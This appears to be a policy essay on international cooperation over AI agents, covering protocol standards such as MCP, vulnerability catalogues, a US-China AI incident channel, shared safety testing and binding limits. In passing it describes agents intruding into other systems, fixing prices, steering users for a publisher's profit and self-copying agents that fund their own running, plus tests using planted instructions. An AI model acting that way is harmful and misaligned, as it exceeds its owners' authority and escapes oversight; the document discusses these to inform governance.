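A shared standard could let a German factory check the ID of a Chinese supplier's AI agent. The closest precedent is the internet. In the 1980s, governments, telephone administrations and large vendors backed a family of protocols called OSI, which national delegations negotiated before anyone had built working versions. The engineers of the IETF, by contrast, required working software with each proposal and gave governments no formal role. Bucknall and colleagues recount that OSI became too complex for companies to build compatible products easily. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email that ran on the IETF's protocols. Those protocols became the standard without a treaty, which is encouraging for engineers in countries that distrust each other.

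The same history is discouraging for security. The IETF standardised HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it became widespread after a free service began issuing the necessary certificates, browsers started warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it for federal websites. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address directory against forgery, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. Each operator pays for the upgrade but gains little until others upgrade too.

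Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of the login systems of servers for MCP, an agent protocol, in which 96.6% of the servers tested had a flaw in how they registered clients. MCP's developers introduced a different method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work. An international agreement on a secure standard would face the same compatibility problem with every server already in use.

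The comparison with the internet fails partly because publicly funded researchers developed its protocols over decades, while companies developed those for agents in months. MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers after about 15 months, and the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. That leaves much less time to correct a mistake in a protocol before everyone depends on it. An internet standard also only has to deliver data, whereas agents need rules for their conduct as well, because two agents can follow a message standard perfectly while fixing prices.

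### Who could write the standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, have each started developing standards specifically for agents. The AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published relevant work, but Bucknall and colleagues report that its standards so far don't focus on agents. States have a formal voice in the ITU, and ISO works through national standards bodies. Trade rules push governments to base technical regulations on international standards, so an ISO standard can enter national law more easily than a foundation's specification. But ISO usually needs two or three years per standard, while a new version of MCP now comes out every six months.

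The Agentic AI Foundation already hosts the software that people use, MCP and A2A, and in 2026 it added two more projects, agentgateway and Agent Router. Its weakness as a home for an international agreement is that all eight companies with their own board seats are American. Its charter allows only eight such members, so a Chinese or European company can't buy a seat unless one of them leaves. Two comparable funds at the Linux Foundation, for cloud software and for the machine-learning tool PyTorch, give lower-tier members up to three seats. The Agentic AI Foundation could do the same without government help, though people who can't pay for membership would still be left out.

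American law also applies to the Linux Foundation. In October 2024, Linux developers removed about a dozen Russians because of sanctions from the list of people who maintain parts of the system. The Russians could still download the code, but they no longer had a say in what went into it. A Chinese company that depends on MCP has to consider that this could happen to its engineers.

The IETF's formal rules make it harder to capture. Anyone can take part, and a committee of ten randomly selected contributors appoints many of its leaders. But the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards between 2010 and 2019. Large companies pay people to participate full-time, so a volunteer in Nairobi rarely has as many hours to contribute as an engineer paid by Google, even though they may have the same rights.

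Governments also use standards to compete. Bucknall and colleagues quote the stated aim of NIST's agent initiative, which includes cementing US "dominance at the technological frontier". That aim gives other countries a reason to prefer a standard from elsewhere, however good NIST's work is.

### The shared catalogue of software flaws

Countries already share warnings about flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE started in 1999 and the US government funds. It gives each publicly known flaw a single number, in these steps:

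1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the maker of the software or another authorised body. More than 400 companies, projects and agencies in about 40 countries can assign numbers.
2. That body reserves a number, which by itself reveals nothing about the flaw.
3. The developers write a fix.
4. The body publishes a record with the number, the affected versions and a description.

If a flaw affects OpenClaw and three forks that developers in different countries maintain under other names, a single catalogue number lets the factory search its inventory and find every affected agent. It also lets a Korean security company and a Brazilian bank be sure that they mean the same flaw. The catalogue doesn't force anyone to install the fix. It has probably succeeded partly because participants only have to describe a flaw consistently.

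The CVE program, which assigns shared ID numbers to software vulnerabilities, also depends heavily on the US government. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the program was about to expire, and the US cybersecurity agency extended it at the last moment. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database a few weeks later, and China has run national ones for years. Having several databases protects against the failure of one, but only if they all keep using the same ID numbers for the same vulnerabilities.

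The catalogue has a more basic limit as a model for agent incidents, because a CVE record describes a flaw in certain versions of a product, which another version can remove. The three agents that overloaded the estate's supply line had no such flaw. The money-radar skill, which steered users towards products that paid its publisher, worked as its publisher intended. An attack that succeeds against a model in 30% of attempts is also hard to describe as present or absent in a version. A catalogue of agent incidents would need to record the combination of agents, their instructions and how often the failure occurs. Recording this would take much more work and reveal more about the victim.

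### Who learns about an unfixed flaw

Sharing details of a flaw before a fix exists can help attackers. If ten agencies hold the details and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An agency could also exploit the flaw.

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source component used in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. Reporting to the foundation first was right for users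 everywhere, because only the maintainers could publish the official fix.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires early reports to authorities, but only for flaws that attackers already exploit. An agreement on open frameworks could set a similar limit. Maintainers would hear about every flaw first, and governments would get the technical details only after a fix or once an attack had begun. A government that collects flaws for spying would probably refuse to sign, and it would be hard to prove that those that did sign were complying.

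### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) confirms both and says the next round will be in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but the Chinese account called the talks an AI dialogue.

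InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement set no start date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

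Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The channel doesn't appear to have opened by late November.

The idea is sound, though little has come of it yet. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that an agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. A prompt call could prevent retaliation for an accident. But a government might also be tempted to call a deliberate attack an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence, such as logs, that the other side could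 compare with its own.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for alerting each other, and technical staff. He suggests unauthorised access by an agent to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger might produce more alerts than anyone could read, but if the governments wait for the level of harm Chan describes, they might not use the channel until the damage is done.

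Open frameworks are the hardest case for such a channel. Suppose an OpenClaw agent that belongs to a student in Ohio breaks into the scheduling system of a Chinese port. OpenAI had records and could investigate when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the student may not know that anything has happened, and no law requires him to report it. Chinese officials could call their American counterparts within minutes, but the Americans might need weeks to find him. Even a large company can be slow, as OpenAI was in notifying Australia, an American ally. The channel would still be of some use, because American officials could say they hadn't ordered the intrusion and start looking for the agent's owner. Agent IDs would shorten the search if the student had registered his agent.

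### Common tests

Two laboratories can test the same agent and report very different attack success rates. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. A laboratory that tries once per task will report a rate of about 5%, while one that tries 20 times per task and counts any success will report about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both figures are correct, but a government can't compare them without knowing how each laboratory ran its test.

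The international network of AI safety institutes, which has worked on this problem, started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. It later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its third joint exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. The participants tested in several languages, since an agent that refuses a fraudulent request in English may accept it in Swahili, and they used both open-weight and closed models.

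The exercise focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best. That made it easier for governments to take part, because no country's companies had to lose, but it also means the exercise doesn't show whether any agent is safe. Because it tested agents individually, it provides little evidence about networks of agents. The governments' network can't order a developer to change anything.

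More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese organizations Alibaba, Huawei and CAICT. They agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, interruptibility and multi-agent stability. According to the report, the practices behind these principles vary in maturity, and work on multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains is still at the research stage. Contributors took part as individuals, so no government or company has committed to the principles. The listed contributors include people from the British, Korean and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the US government.

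An agreed test for open frameworks would be a modest next step. Each country's institute could install the same version of OpenClaw with its default settings, give it the same 300 tasks with planted instructions, and publish the number of breaches. If the Chinese and American results differed by more than chance would explain, the two teams could compare their logs. Testing whether a sandbox is on reveals no secrets, but testing how well an agent can attack a power station does, so governments would probably keep tests of that kind to themselves or share them only with allies.

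Testing also costs money. A country without an institute has to rely on results from elsewhere, which may not cover its languages or the older computers its people use. If platforms accept only agents certified by a recognised tester, the cost can be a heavy burden on small developers. A $10,000 certificate is 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but half the revenue of a developer who earns $20,000. Recognising tests from any competent laboratory and charging small developers less would reduce this burden.

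### Binding limits

A binding limit could forbid the release of the most capable model weights, or require each country to shut down agents that copy themselves. Inspectors can verify compliance for the largest training projects by counting their thousands of chips and measuring their heavy electricity use, but these checks wouldn't work for an agent framework, which runs on a laptop. A treaty on frameworks would therefore have to require governments to act where they have control, through hosting companies, banks and registries.

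The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It is open to countries outside Europe and commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, but it contains no specific duty on how they interact. It excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies. China took no part in the negotiations. Countries that already agree on a lot could later add a protocol on agents, but the convention seems a poor place for the United States and China to reach agreements.

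The main advantage of the United Nations is that nearly every country has a seat, including those without a large AI company. Those countries are the most likely to receive agents built elsewhere without having had a say in how they work. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses. Neither can impose rules. The UN's practical contribution on agents so far is the ITU's work on standards. Any binding UN agreement would have to overcome American opposition. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

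The understanding on military AI from the same summit shows how informal and vague a limit between the two powers can be. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement. The two governments have not decided which operations count as major or how much involvement is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

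### National versions and permissive countries

Countries that can't agree on a framework may each adopt their own version. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes two groups that could become the basis for separate versions. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, which has grown to 37 members, mostly from the Global South. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories. The division is incomplete, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and Singapore wants its systems to work with American and Chinese ones.

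Separate versions would make security work harder. Developers would have to adapt every fix to each version, and a gateway would have to translate between versions. If an American agent ID lists a spending limit and the Chinese format has no such field, the gateway drops the limit and the receiving agent may act as if there is none. Some variety is useful, though, because a flaw in one version won't affect all the others. The best outcome may be several frameworks that share a message format and a catalogue of flaws.

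A project can also move to escape a rule. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. An agent framework could move more easily, since it needs no factory and its developers may never have shared an office. A country with strict rules might then lose influence over software that its citizens still use.

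Maritime law offers a partial answer. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with lax rules, and port authorities responded by inspecting foreign ships whatever flag they fly. A country could similarly apply its requirements to every agent that uses its banks and online services, wherever the framework's foundation is based. The comparison is imperfect because a bank may not notice that an agent is using a customer's password, whereas port officials can see a ship arrive.

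Such checks could also reach agents that cover their own running costs. If one permissive country lets copies run for a long time, their population there grows even if every other country shuts them down promptly. But in the earlier example, a 15% cut in income was enough to reverse the growth, and banks in other countries could impose a cut of that size. Countries that control payments can therefore partly offset the effect of a permissive country, unless the agents steal.

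### Whether cooperation can survive the rivalry

The case for optimism is that rivals use the same code. If a flaw in OpenClaw lets criminals take over agents, Tencent's customers and American companies need the same fix, and neither gains by leaving the other exposed to a worm that can spread back to them. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about open-weight models, which can't be recalled after release and whose risks cross borders. They argue that sharing much of the research on safety puts participants at little or no competitive disadvantage. That seems true of sandbox designs and formats for reporting incidents, but less true of research on how to break into systems.

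Much of this work also doesn't depend on agreements between national leaders. A maintainer in Shanghai can send a fix directly to one in Vienna. Some governments are also avoiding exclusive commitments. The Standard reports that Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China on safety and governance days after signing a Pax Silica declaration.

The pessimistic case rests on what the two governments did while they talked. On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, told a panel that September's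 limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, and Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. After the midterm elections, Trump is also less able to deliver what he promises.

Each case seems right, but about different agreements. Engineers and companies can keep developing standards and sharing warnings about flaws, though sanctions may exclude some of them. Common tests of ordinary safety features seem achievable if the institutes find a way to include Chinese laboratories. Binding limits will probably stall because they require trust the two governments don't have and inspections neither has offered.

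The incident channel lies between these. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for "a habit of talking" in the title of *Before the first AI crisis*. A channel that carries minor alerts every month would be more dependable in an emergency than one nobody has used. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of an incident and a named office in each country would be more useful than another general promise of guardrails.
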